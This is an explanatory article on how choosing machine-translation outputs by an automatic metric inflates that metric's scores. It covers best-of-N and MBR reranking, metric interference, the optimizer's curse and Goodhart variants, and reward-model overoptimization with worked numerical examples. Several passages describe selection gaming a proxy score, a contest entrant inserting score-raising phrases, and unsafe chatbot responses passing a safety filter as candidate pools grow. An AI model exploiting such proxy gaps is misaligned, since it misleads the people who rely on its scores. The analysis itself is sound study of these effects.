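# Metric bias in reranking: how choosing outputs by an automatic metric distorts the comparison of systems

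## How reranking works and where the evaluation metric enters

A machine translation system can produce many translations of the same sentence. In reranking, developers have the system generate a candidate pool (several outputs for one input), score every candidate with an automatic quality metric, and keep the highest-scoring one. This usually raises the system's scores. Metric bias is the part of this increase that does not come from better translations. It becomes a practical problem when a team picks its outputs with a metric and then presents the same metric's score as proof of quality, for example in a comparison with a system that produced only one translation per sentence.

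Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. A system translated an English sentence about a committee postponing a meeting into German. Its default translation scored 52.8 on chrF, a metric that counts character sequences shared with a human translation. Using chrF to choose from a pool of translations gave a different one, which scored 54.2. The chosen translation used *postponieren*, a rare Latinate verb that looks like the English "postpone", where the human translator used the ordinary *verschieben*. On COMET, which was not used to make the choice, the score fell from 77.3 to 76.3. This is only one sentence, but an evaluation based on chrF alone would have recorded an improvement.

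*Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent general translation contests at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, used reranking either while translating or while building their training data. In some studies, human raters have scored the reranked translations higher.

### Choosing by probability and choosing by score

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the source text x and the tokens already written. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step t:

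yₜ = argmax over w of p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The result is a single output, produced without any quality metric. Beam search, a common alternative, keeps several partial translations at once to try to find the output with the highest total probability p(y | x).

Probability is a weak guide to quality, though. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the German idiom *mit Ansage*, used of an outbreak that people could see coming. Beam search produced a translation with the literal "with announcement", which had a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator correctly used "predictably", but that translation had a log-probability of −18.1, making it millions of times less probable under the model. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing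 that the most probable output is often the empty string, an extreme form of the same failure.

Reranking therefore separates the writing from the choosing. Chen and colleagues cover all its variants with one formula, in which C is the candidate pool and r is whatever score the developers have settled on:

ŷ = argmax over y in C of r(y; x, C)

The procedure can only return a candidate from the pool C, so the pool matters as much as the score. Beam search tends to fill the pool with near-duplicates. Random sampling gives more variety but also more bad candidates. Pool sizes in the research range from under ten to over a thousand. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 candidates for every sentence in *When is more search useful?*

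The simplest choice of r is a quality estimation (QE) metric, which scores a translation from the source text alone. Best-of-N then means:

ŷ = argmax over y in C of QE(x, y)

The metric scores each candidate independently, so N candidates take N runs, and adding another candidate doesn't change the existing scores. Fernandes and colleagues also tried a tuned version, in which r is a weighted sum of several QE metrics and the model's log-probability. They set the weights to maximise a reference-based metric on a separate validation set.

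### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Many of the better-established metrics compare a translation with a human reference, and at translation time there is no reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by letting the other candidates stand in for it. Freitag and colleagues derive the method in steps. Ideally one would choose the candidate with the highest expected similarity u(y, r) to a reference r, averaged over all the translations that competent humans might write. Nobody has that distribution, so MBR substitutes the model's own. Summing over every sentence the model could write is impossible, so a random sample has to do, and in the usual set-up that sample is the candidate pool itself:

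ŷ = argmax over y in C of (1/N) × Σ u(y, y′), summing over all y′ in C

Each step can go wrong. The model's distribution may differ from the human one. The metric may give odd scores when a mediocre machine translation serves as the reference. Human judges may dislike even a candidate that scores well against a real human reference, because the search can find sentences unlike any the metric's developers had in mind.

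For example, suppose that in a pool of three candidates, A and B make the same mistake and C is correct. The metric scores A and B at 0.9 against each other, and C at 0.6 against both.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average over the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shared error) | – | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B (shared error) | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C (correct) | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.60 |

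MBR returns A or B, both of which contain the mistake. (The formula above also counts each candidate's similarity to itself, 1.0, which raises the averages to 0.83, 0.83 and 0.73 but doesn't change the order.) If we add a second correct candidate, D, with similarity 0.9 to C and 0.6 to A and B, all four candidates tie at an average of 0.7. With a third correct candidate of the same kind, the correct ones average 0.75 and A and B drop to 0.675. MBR therefore works like a vote weighted by similarity. It helps when the model's mistakes differ from one another, but when most of the candidates share a mistake, it tends to select one of them.

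In this example, the translation model makes the mistake, and the metric determines how much it affects the scores in the table. A metric that is barely sensitive to a wrong name would score each of the three candidates near 0.9 against the others, and the choice would then depend on whatever other differences affect the scores.

MBR compares the candidates with each other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, it needs 1,048,576 comparisons per sentence, while best-of-N needs 1,024 QE scores. Fernandes and colleagues propose ranking all N candidates with QE metrics, then running MBR on only the best M. Cutting 200 candidates to 50 this way would take 2,500 comparisons plus the QE scores, instead of the 40,000 comparisons needed for full MBR.

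### The metrics and what they stand in for

Lexical metrics measure how much an output overlaps with a human reference. BLEU combines the shares of one- to four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and it penalises outputs that are too short. chrF compares character sequences instead. Both are quick to compute and easy to inspect, but they mark down a correct paraphrase for using different words from the reference.

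Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict human quality scores. BLEURT takes the translation and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source text. MetricX is a more recent family. Learned metrics handle paraphrase better than word-overlap metrics do, and Freitag and colleagues note that they also track human judgement more closely. QE metrics such as CometKiwi and MetricX-QE are learned metrics that don't need a reference, so best-of-N can use them on new text.

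An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used one for their whole selection step. Two models, Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4, each translated a text eight times, with an instruction after each attempt to improve on it. The judge then compared the candidates two at a time and answered "A", "B" or "tie". It compared each pair in both orders, because LLM judges often change their verdict when the order changes. The candidate with the best balance of wins over losses in each group of eight became a finalist, and further comparisons across the groups decided which of the two finalists to submit. As with MBR, the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of candidates, and eight candidates need 56 calls to the judge.

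These metrics all stand in for true quality, which researchers estimate by asking people. Under the MQM protocol (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional annotators mark each error and label its category and severity. In the weighting that Freitag and colleagues use, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so a translation with one major error and two minor non-punctuation errors scores 7. Lower scores are better. Under ESA (Error Span Annotation), annotators mark major and minor errors without categorizing them, then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100.

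Human scores are noisy too. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ESA that shows several translations of the same text side by side. Showing three at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and made annotators agree more. Two annotators scoring the same translation still differed by 17 points on average. A single rating should therefore carry little weight, though human scores become dependable over many sentences.

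### When the score depends on itself

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give the problem a formal definition. Ordinarily a metric M estimates quality from the input x, the system's output h(x) and a reference r:

q = M(x, h(x), r)

Metric interference occurs when a metric has also helped to determine the output:

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Here M′ is the selection metric and M the evaluation metric. If they are the same, the outputs being evaluated were chosen for their high scores on that very metric. The definition also covers different metrics that are spuriously correlated, which means they agree with each other more than their shared agreement with human judges would explain. Pombal and colleagues think this is likely for most learned metrics, because developers train them on similar data with similar architectures. The general pattern is known as Goodhart's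 law, which says that a measure becomes worse once people start to aim at it.

Interference is direct when the metric picks among finished outputs, as in best-of-N and MBR. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag point out in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) that when the same QE metric is used for selection and evaluation, best-of-N scores highest by definition, because no other way of choosing from the same pool can score higher. MBR is slightly less certain to score highest on its own metric, because selection compares candidates with each other, while evaluation compares the chosen candidate with a human reference.

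Indirect interference acts through the model's weights, θ, so the output becomes h(x; θ(M′)). Developers may have used the metric to filter the training data, or to rank pairs of outputs for preference tuning, which trains a model towards the higher-scoring output in each pair. Such a system can use plain greedy decoding, and nothing in how it runs would reveal the metric's influence.

Pombal and colleagues tested the filtering case by training the same small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a collection of 10 million. They selected the pairs either at random or by highest score on CometKiwi, on MetricX-QE or on the QE version of xCOMET, another learned metric. For English to Chinese, the CometKiwi-filtered model came first on CometKiwi, the MetricX-filtered model on MetricX and the xCOMET-filtered model on xCOMET. All three beat random selection on most metrics, so filtering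 very probably helped, but the learned metrics cannot show which filter is best.

Direct interference distorted the scores more. The CometKiwi filter had raised both COMET and BLEU, but when the same researchers ran MBR with COMET over pools of just 20 candidates, again for English to Chinese, COMET rose from 87.22 to 88.38 while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21.

The overlap is not always obvious in real pipelines. The tuned reranker of Fernandes and colleagues runs only QE metrics at translation time, but its weights were set using a reference-based metric, so evaluating with that metric afterwards introduces interference. Wu and colleagues used Gemini-3.5-Flash as both the judge and one of the two translators, so in the last comparison it judges its own translation against one from GPT-5.4. LLM judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family, according to earlier studies cited by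 Pombal and colleagues.

Garcia Gilabert and colleagues ran MBR with COMET-22 and measured the gain with the same metric, because they wanted to predict how the selection score would grow with more candidates. Using the metric twice is fair here, since their claim is about that score, and they warn that the gains may not carry over to other metrics. They also selected with CometKiwi-22 and evaluated with COMET-22, a setup they describe as decoupled. That description looks too generous by Pombal and colleagues' definition, because the two metrics come from one family. Chen and colleagues went further by adding an LLM-based metric to their evaluation, because it works differently from the COMET-type metrics they used for reranking.

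### Picking outputs, comparing systems, choosing models

Much of the confusion comes from using one metric for different purposes. To pick an output, a metric has to rank the candidates for a single source text correctly, which it can do even if it scores them all far too high. To compare systems, its average bias over a whole test set has to be the same for every system. A team choosing which model to develop further or release also relies on such a comparison, but a mistake there has lasting effects because the rejected model gets no more work and the team may go on to tune the chosen one with the same metric.

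A metric that is good at one job is not necessarily good at another. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while older reference-based metrics did better on individual segments. The same tools are nevertheless used for different jobs. The 2026 WMT contest for evaluation tools (WMT, 2026) made reference translations an optional input so that it could cover both scoring after the fact and quality estimation during translation. Unlike in earlier years, those references were to come from post-edited machine translations or from synthetic generation and selection.

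The organisers of the translation contest have become warier of using metrics to compare systems. In 2025 they published an automatic ranking before the human one, warning in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank. WMT (2026) announced that the 2026 edition would have no preliminary automatic ranking and that human annotators would assess every submitted system except obviously broken ones. Entrants could still use any metric to pick their outputs.

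## Why the highest-scoring candidate is overrated

The WMT organisers' worry about automatic rankings has a statistical basis. A translation can score highest in its candidate pool because it is good, because the metric happens to overrate it, or both. Choosing the top scorer therefore favours overrated translations as well as good ones, so the chosen translation's score is too high on average. A small model shows how large this error is.

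### The winner's score in a simple model

Suppose that a system writes N candidates for a sentence. Each candidate has a true quality Q, and the metric misjudges that quality by an error E, so the score is

S = Q + E

The scale is centered on the system's average candidate, so Q averages zero. E also averages zero, which means the metric is right on average when no selection takes place. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s_Q and s_E. Because they are independent, the metric is as likely to overrate a bad translation as a good one, and the standard deviation of the score is √(s_Q² + s_E²).

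The model also uses e_N, the average value of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has no simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists computed values, such as 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 2.59 for 128. A common approximation, √(2 ln N), is much too high at these sizes, giving 1.67 for four draws and 3.12 for 128.

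The N scores are draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(s_Q² + s_E²), so the highest of them averages

apparent gain = e_N × √(s_Q² + s_E²)

An evaluation with the same metric would record this as the improvement over the average candidate. The true gain takes one more step. Among all candidates that receive a given score S, the average quality is

average Q given S = S × s_Q² / (s_Q² + s_E²)

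If quality and error vary equally, for instance, a candidate with a score of 3 has on average a quality of 1.5 and an error of 1.5. The other candidates' scores add no information about this one's quality, so the same rule holds for the winner:

true gain = e_N × s_Q² / √(s_Q² + s_E²)

Dividing the true gain by the apparent gain gives the share of the improvement that is real:

real share = s_Q² / (s_Q² + s_E²)

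The share of the apparent gain that is real does not depend on the number of candidates, N, because a larger pool raises the apparent gain and the true gain in the same proportion. It depends only on how much the candidates differ in quality compared with how much the metric's errors differ, and it equals the square of the correlation between score and quality within the pool. At a correlation of 0.9, 81% of the apparent gain would be real, compared with 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

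The table shows this for s_Q = s_E = 1, including at N = 128, the pool size Kovacs and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Candidates (N) | Apparent gain | True gain | Quality of the best candidate in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 128 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 2.59 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 3.25 |

Reranking improves quality in every row. With 128 candidates, the chosen translation is 1.83 standard deviations better than the average one, which is 71% of the 2.59 that a perfect metric would gain. No way of choosing from the pool could beat a perfect metric, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves for a similar normal model of best-of-N. But the imperfect metric gives the chosen translation a score of 3.67, well above even the average quality of the best candidate, 2.59.

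The overstatement is half the apparent gain in each row, so it rises from 0.73 with four candidates to 2.30 with 1,024. The absolute amount is what matters when we compare the score with another system's.

### How the better system loses

We can compare the system that reranks 128 candidates with a stronger model that uses greedy decoding, whose translations have an average true quality of 2.2 on the same scale. These translations were not selected from a larger set, so the metric's errors on them average zero and their expected score is also 2.2.

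The greedy system has higher true quality than the reranked system (2.2 against 1.83), but the reranked system scores higher on the metric (3.67 against 2.2). The metric would produce the same wrong ranking for any greedy system whose true quality lies between 1.83 and 3.67.

A larger test set doesn't help, because averaging over thousands of sentences removes only chance variation. The winner's error is positive on average for every sentence, so the mean settles at 3.67 instead of 1.83. A significance test would make the team more confident in the wrong ranking.

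Whether the metric ranks these two systems correctly depends on the pool size. With four candidates, the reranked system scores 1.46 on the metric, which correctly places it below the greedy system. From 11 candidates up to several hundred, the metric ranks the reranked system higher even though it is worse. With 1,024, the reranked system's true quality reaches 2.30 and it is better, but its lead is 2.39 on the metric and only 0.10 in quality. A team that keeps enlarging its pool could therefore see the reranked system take the lead on the metric long before it does in quality.

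Reranking both systems cancels the overstatement if they have the same pool size and the same spread of quality and of errors. But the errors depend on the translations, and the metric may be less accurate on one system's outputs. Suppose that two systems have candidates of equal average quality, with s_Q = 1 and N = 128 for both, but that the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on one system and 0.5 on the other. The system with the larger errors scores 3.67 and has a true quality of 1.83, while the other scores 2.90 and has a true quality of 2.32. The metric ranks them in the wrong order, even though the team treated both identically.

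### Evaluating with a different metric

In the model, selecting with one metric and evaluating with another corrects the bias only under a strict condition. Researchers had often relied on this fix, and Kovacs and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the assumption behind it had "never been tested".

Let the evaluation metric give the score S′ = Q + E′, where E′ has the same standard deviation as E and the two errors have a correlation of r. The winner's error on the selection metric averages e_N × s_E² / √(s_Q² + s_E²), which is the apparent gain minus the true gain. A fraction r of that error carries over to the evaluation metric, so the winner's average score there is

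e_N × (s_Q² + r × s_E²) / √(s_Q² + s_E²)

The table gives the results for the same two systems as before.

| | Reranked system (N = 128) | Greedy system | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.83 | 2.2 | Greedy |
| Selection metric (r = 1) | 3.67 | 2.2 | Reranked |
| Evaluation metric, r = 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.2 | Reranked |
| Evaluation metric, r = 0 | 1.83 | 2.2 | Greedy |

With r = 0.5, the new metric removes half of the overstatement but still ranks the wrong system higher. The ranking is correct only when r is below about 0.2, and the score is accurate only when r = 0. Making the metric's errors smaller would also reduce the overstatement proportionally, but would not remove it while the errors remained correlated.

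Human ratings have an advantage here even when they are imprecise. Two annotators may differ by many points on one translation, but if their errors are unrelated to the metric's, those errors average out over many sentences. They make the comparison less certain but don't favour the reranked system.

The r in this formula is a correlation between errors, and researchers more often publish correlations between scores. The two are easy to confuse. When both metrics have errors of the same size, the correlation between their scores within a pool is

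(s_Q² + r × s_E²) / (s_Q² + s_E²)

For s_Q = s_E and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.75, which is also the correlation that Pombal and colleagues report between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. But r need not be 0.5 for those two metrics. Two metrics with unrelated errors would also have a score correlation of 0.75 if the variance in quality were three times the variance in error. The metrics may agree because both are good or because both make the same mistakes. Distinguishing these cases requires human judgement, which is why Pombal and colleagues include it in their definition of metric interference.

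A gain on a second metric is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. In the model, the gain on the evaluation metric divided by the gain on the selection metric equals the correlation between their scores. In the example, 75% of the apparent gain also appears on the evaluation metric, but only 50% of the apparent gain is real.

### The optimizer's curse

The same effect occurs outside translation. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its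 estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average shortfall would be 2.04.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options, but an error made their published figures too small. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At two standard deviations, it rises from 0.05 to 0.21, even though the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time. A reranking metric can therefore choose well in most pools and still overstate the result.

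The result doesn't depend on normal distributions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out a short proof. Call the chosen candidate k and the truly best candidate m. Then

Q_k − S_k ≤ Q_k − S_m ≤ Q_m − S_m

The first step holds because k has the highest score, so S_k is at least S_m. The second holds because m has the highest quality. If the metric's error on every candidate averages zero, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, which is the chosen candidate's quality minus its score, averages zero or less. This average is zero only if the metric always finds the best candidate. This argument gives the direction of the overstatement, but calculating its size relies on the model's normal distribution.

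In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out that choosing the highest estimate may be a perfectly good decision even though the estimate overstates what the choice is worth. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates this overestimate from regret. The overestimate is the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value. Regret is the value lost by not choosing the best option, and it depends only on which option was chosen, whatever its estimate. In the 128-candidate example, regret is 2.59 − 1.83 = 0.76, while the overestimate is 1.83. A team that only wants to publish good translations should care about regret, but the overestimate also matters if the team uses the chosen translations' scores to compare systems.

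Statisticians call the wider pattern regression to the mean. Students with the highest marks on an exam tend to do less well on the next one, because some of them were lucky the first time. The same arithmetic applies when breeders select the animals that score best on some trait. The offspring keep only a fraction of their parents' advantage, and this fraction is called heritability. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive the model's formulas for language models that rewrite their own instructions, and note that the result is the breeders' equation. In reranking, the share of the gain that is real corresponds to heritability.

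The exam comparison is imperfect because a student's luck can change from one exam to the next, while a learned metric normally gives the same sentence the same score every time. Rescoring the winner with the same metric therefore produces the same inflated score.

### When fresh data is not enough

The usual way to correct for the optimizer's curse is to use a second estimate whose errors are independent of those in the estimate used to make the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this second estimate is right on average for the chosen option. This is the r = 0 case, and it is why machine learning models are tested on data that were not used to choose them. It is difficult, however, to find translation metrics whose errors are independent of each other.

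Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that a separately trained evaluation model can still overestimate the value of the chosen policy. They study policies, such as rules for assigning refugees to cities, that researchers both choose and evaluate with predictive models. A policy's estimated value equals its true value plus the evaluation model's average error on the decisions the policy makes. Training the evaluation model on separate data keeps it from repeating the first model's random noise, but doesn't remove systematic errors that both models share.

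Their simplest example has an outcome that rises steadily with the size of a treatment, peaks near the maximum treatment, and then drops to zero. A researcher fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data. If the peak is at 90% of the maximum treatment, the line fits well almost everywhere. But a researcher who uses it to choose the best treatment will pick the maximum, where the line predicts 95% of the peak outcome and the actual outcome is zero. Fitting a second line to fresh data from the same source gives the same line and the same false prediction. In the terms used above, the two models' errors have a correlation of 1, although the models share no data points.

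The effect can be large in a realistic setting. Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee data in which no assignment could improve employment over random placement, and the standard model-based evaluation still showed gains of about 60%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that met their criteria, 53 evaluated policies with a method open to this bias, and 35 of those used exactly the same model to choose policies and to evaluate them.

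Translation metrics from different research groups differ, but their training has much in common, so they may all fail to detect a type of error that human ratings rarely cover. Choosing the highest-scoring of 128 candidates tends to select translations with such errors.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards the average before anyone uses it. In the normal model, the correction multiplies the winner's score by the real share, which turns 3.67 back into 1.83. This requires knowing both s_Q and s_E, but we can estimate only the two combined from a metric's scores. Separating them requires an outside measure of quality, and guessing their values wrongly leaves part of the bias in place.

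### What the model assumes

Hu and Tang tested the formulas on real data, though not on translation. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, producing four rewrites per round. Hu and Tang picked the best rewrite on a small set of test items, then measured how much of its advantage over the round's average remained on other items. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 items, the normal model's prediction of this share was off by 0.064 on average. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage was real. The normal model overestimated the share when a few rewrites had extreme effects, and using the actual distribution of effects cut the average error to 0.034. These results support the formulas but give little indication of how large the real share is for a translation metric, because the measurement errors in these experiments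 came from having few test items and would shrink with more.

Hu and Tang also allow for an error that all the candidates in a round share. It changes every score equally, so it does not affect the choice. For translation, E should therefore include only errors that differ between candidates for the same sentence. If a metric underrates every translation of a difficult legal sentence equally, the reranker still picks the same candidate. Likewise, the correlation within a pool determines the real share. A metric might do well across a whole test set mainly by separating easy sentences from hard ones, and its real share could then be much lower than its overall correlation suggests.

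The model also treats the candidates as independent draws. Near-duplicates from beam search have nearly the same quality and the same errors, so a pool of 128 may behave like a much smaller one. In MBR decoding, the candidates' scores also depend on one another, so the formulas fit best-of-N with a QE metric more closely, but both methods can overrate the candidate they select.

The most consequential assumption is that the metric's error is independent of quality, with the same spread for good and bad candidates. Under this assumption, the true quality of the selected candidate keeps rising as N grows, however poor the metric, as long as s_Q is above zero. But real metrics may make larger errors on bad outputs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that even when scores are normally distributed, further sampling can be harmful if the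 scores of incorrect answers are spread widely enough.

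## When stronger selection starts to lower true quality

If the metric's errors are normal and independent of quality, adding candidates never lowers true quality on average, even though the metric overrates the winner by more and more. But experiments with language models have often found that true quality rises at first, peaks and then falls while the metric's score keeps climbing. Past the peak, a team spends extra compute on candidates that make its output worse.

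Letting the errors depend on quality is not enough to produce a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse normal errors that have a covariance c with quality. In the notation used earlier, the average quality of a candidate with score S is then

average Q given S = S × (s_Q² + c) / (s_Q² + s_E² + 2c)

This is a straight line for any c. It slopes upwards whenever quality varies more than the errors do, so the winner's expected quality rises with every added candidate. It can slope downwards if the errors vary more and worse candidates tend to get larger errors in their favour. With s_Q = 1, s_E = 2 and a correlation of −0.8 between quality and error, each extra point of score goes with a third of a point less quality on average, so adding even a second candidate lowers the winner's expected quality. For the winner's quality to rise and then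 fall as candidates are added, average quality has to rise with the score over most of the range and drop near the top, which a straight line cannot do.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call the upward-sloping case benign. As the score threshold rises, the correlation between score and quality among the candidates above it shrinks towards zero, but their average quality keeps growing. A metric may therefore still be useful for finding the best candidates even if it can barely rank them.

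### Rare bad candidates with very high scores

A small change to the normal model makes true quality peak and then fall as the pool grows. We still have s_Q = s_E = 1, but one candidate in 1,000 is seriously bad, with a true quality of −3, and has some feature that raises its score to 10. Ordinary candidates practically never score that high, so a bad candidate wins every pool that contains one. A pool of N candidates contains at least one bad candidate with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

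| Candidates (N) | Chance that a bad candidate wins | Average metric score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.62 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 3.73 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 12% | 4.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 8.06 | −1.10 |

True quality peaks at around 60 candidates. With 1,024, the chosen translation is on average worse than one picked at random, even though its metric score is the best so far.

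The usual checks on a metric would probably miss the fault. The correlation between score and quality across all candidates drops only from 0.71 to 0.67, and a random sample of 500 candidates has a 61% chance of containing no bad ones.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove a more general result in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They study chatbots that generate several responses, discard those that a safety model rejects, and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer, so it plays the same role as a QE metric in translation. Some unsafe responses get past the safety model, and whether one of them is returned depends on how often safe and unsafe responses reach the top of the reward scale. If 1% of all responses are unsafe ones that pass the filter and outscore every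 possible safe response, the chance of returning an unsafe response is at least 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. In the paper's experiments with language models, unsafe responses that passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one as the number of candidates grew.

### Errors with heavy tails

The bad candidates in the table have enormous errors as well as low quality. Enormous errors unrelated to quality can also cause a decline, but a milder one that cancels the benefit of reranking without making the output worse than average.

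*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that stronger selection can lower true quality when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of its exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows, which is true of power laws but not of normal distributions. When the errors have a much heavier tail than quality, a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error on a candidate of ordinary quality, rather than from a fairly large error combined with fairly high quality. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the candidates above it therefore returns to the average of all candidates. If the errors have thin tails, like normal ones, and are independent of quality, average quality above the threshold keeps rising as long as better candidates exist.

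Even with thin tails, stronger selection can lower true quality when the metric's accuracy varies with quality. In an example from the same paper, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the metric is perfect except on candidates within one standard deviation of the average. On those, its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The metric is right on average at every level of quality. But middling candidates are so common that the few with large positive errors outnumber the excellent candidates among the highest scores. Working the example through gives an average quality of 0.74 for candidates that score above 1, 0.57 for those above 2, and 0.32 for those above 4.

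Stronger selection can also push true quality below the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and quality can be negatively correlated among the top scorers when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the worst candidates get the largest errors, and average quality above the threshold falls to the lowest possible value. It falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail, so tail thickness is a poor guide to the harm from selection once error and quality are related.

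Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normal. Starling's results on random strings of tokens were less clear, but a search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme. Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain the declines in true quality that others have seen with reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is instead a link between error and quality. They did not test any translation metrics.

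### Goodhart's law and its four variants

People often attribute declines like these to Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern often breaks down when policymakers try to use it to guide policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by this name.

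Regressional Goodhart is the effect seen in the normal model, where selection favours the metric's errors along with quality. For example, the winner among 128 candidates scores 3.67 but has a true quality of 1.83. Every reranker with an imperfect metric has this problem.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches outputs for which the usual relationship between metric and quality no longer holds. Suppose a QE metric has learned that fuller translations are better, because the most common fault in the ordinary translations it learned from is leaving things out. From a pool of 1,000 random samples, it might then choose one that adds details that are not in the source. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate. Reranking alone can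 cause it, because a larger pool contains stranger candidates.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, careful translators may use more formal vocabulary, and a metric trained on their work may learn to reward formality. Choosing the most formal candidate from one system's pool won't make the translation more accurate. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this variant as intervening on the metric without moving the goal. That stricter definition fits preference tuning better than reranking, because tuning changes how the system writes, while reranking only chooses among existing texts.

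Adversarial Goodhart requires someone to game the metric deliberately. An entrant in an automatically scored contest might discover a phrase that raises the score and have the system insert it into some candidates. Reranking cannot cause adversarial Goodhart by itself, but it would reliably select those candidates.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

Measuring a decline with human raters is expensive because each pool size needs new ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, avoided this cost by using a model in place of human raters. The scores of this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, defined true quality. It compared 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses, always labeling the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters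 on 90% of these comparisons. Each proxy picked the response it scored highest from n new ones, and the gold model scored that response to measure its true quality.

To express the strength of selection, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen responses has moved from that of ordinary ones. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, with a natural logarithm:

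KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It is 0 when n = 1 and grows slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in a large pool. With d = √KL, this curve fitted the gold score, measured as the gain over an ordinary response:

R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using pools of up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where its predictions remained accurate.

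The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d = 1.67, which corresponds to about 43 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

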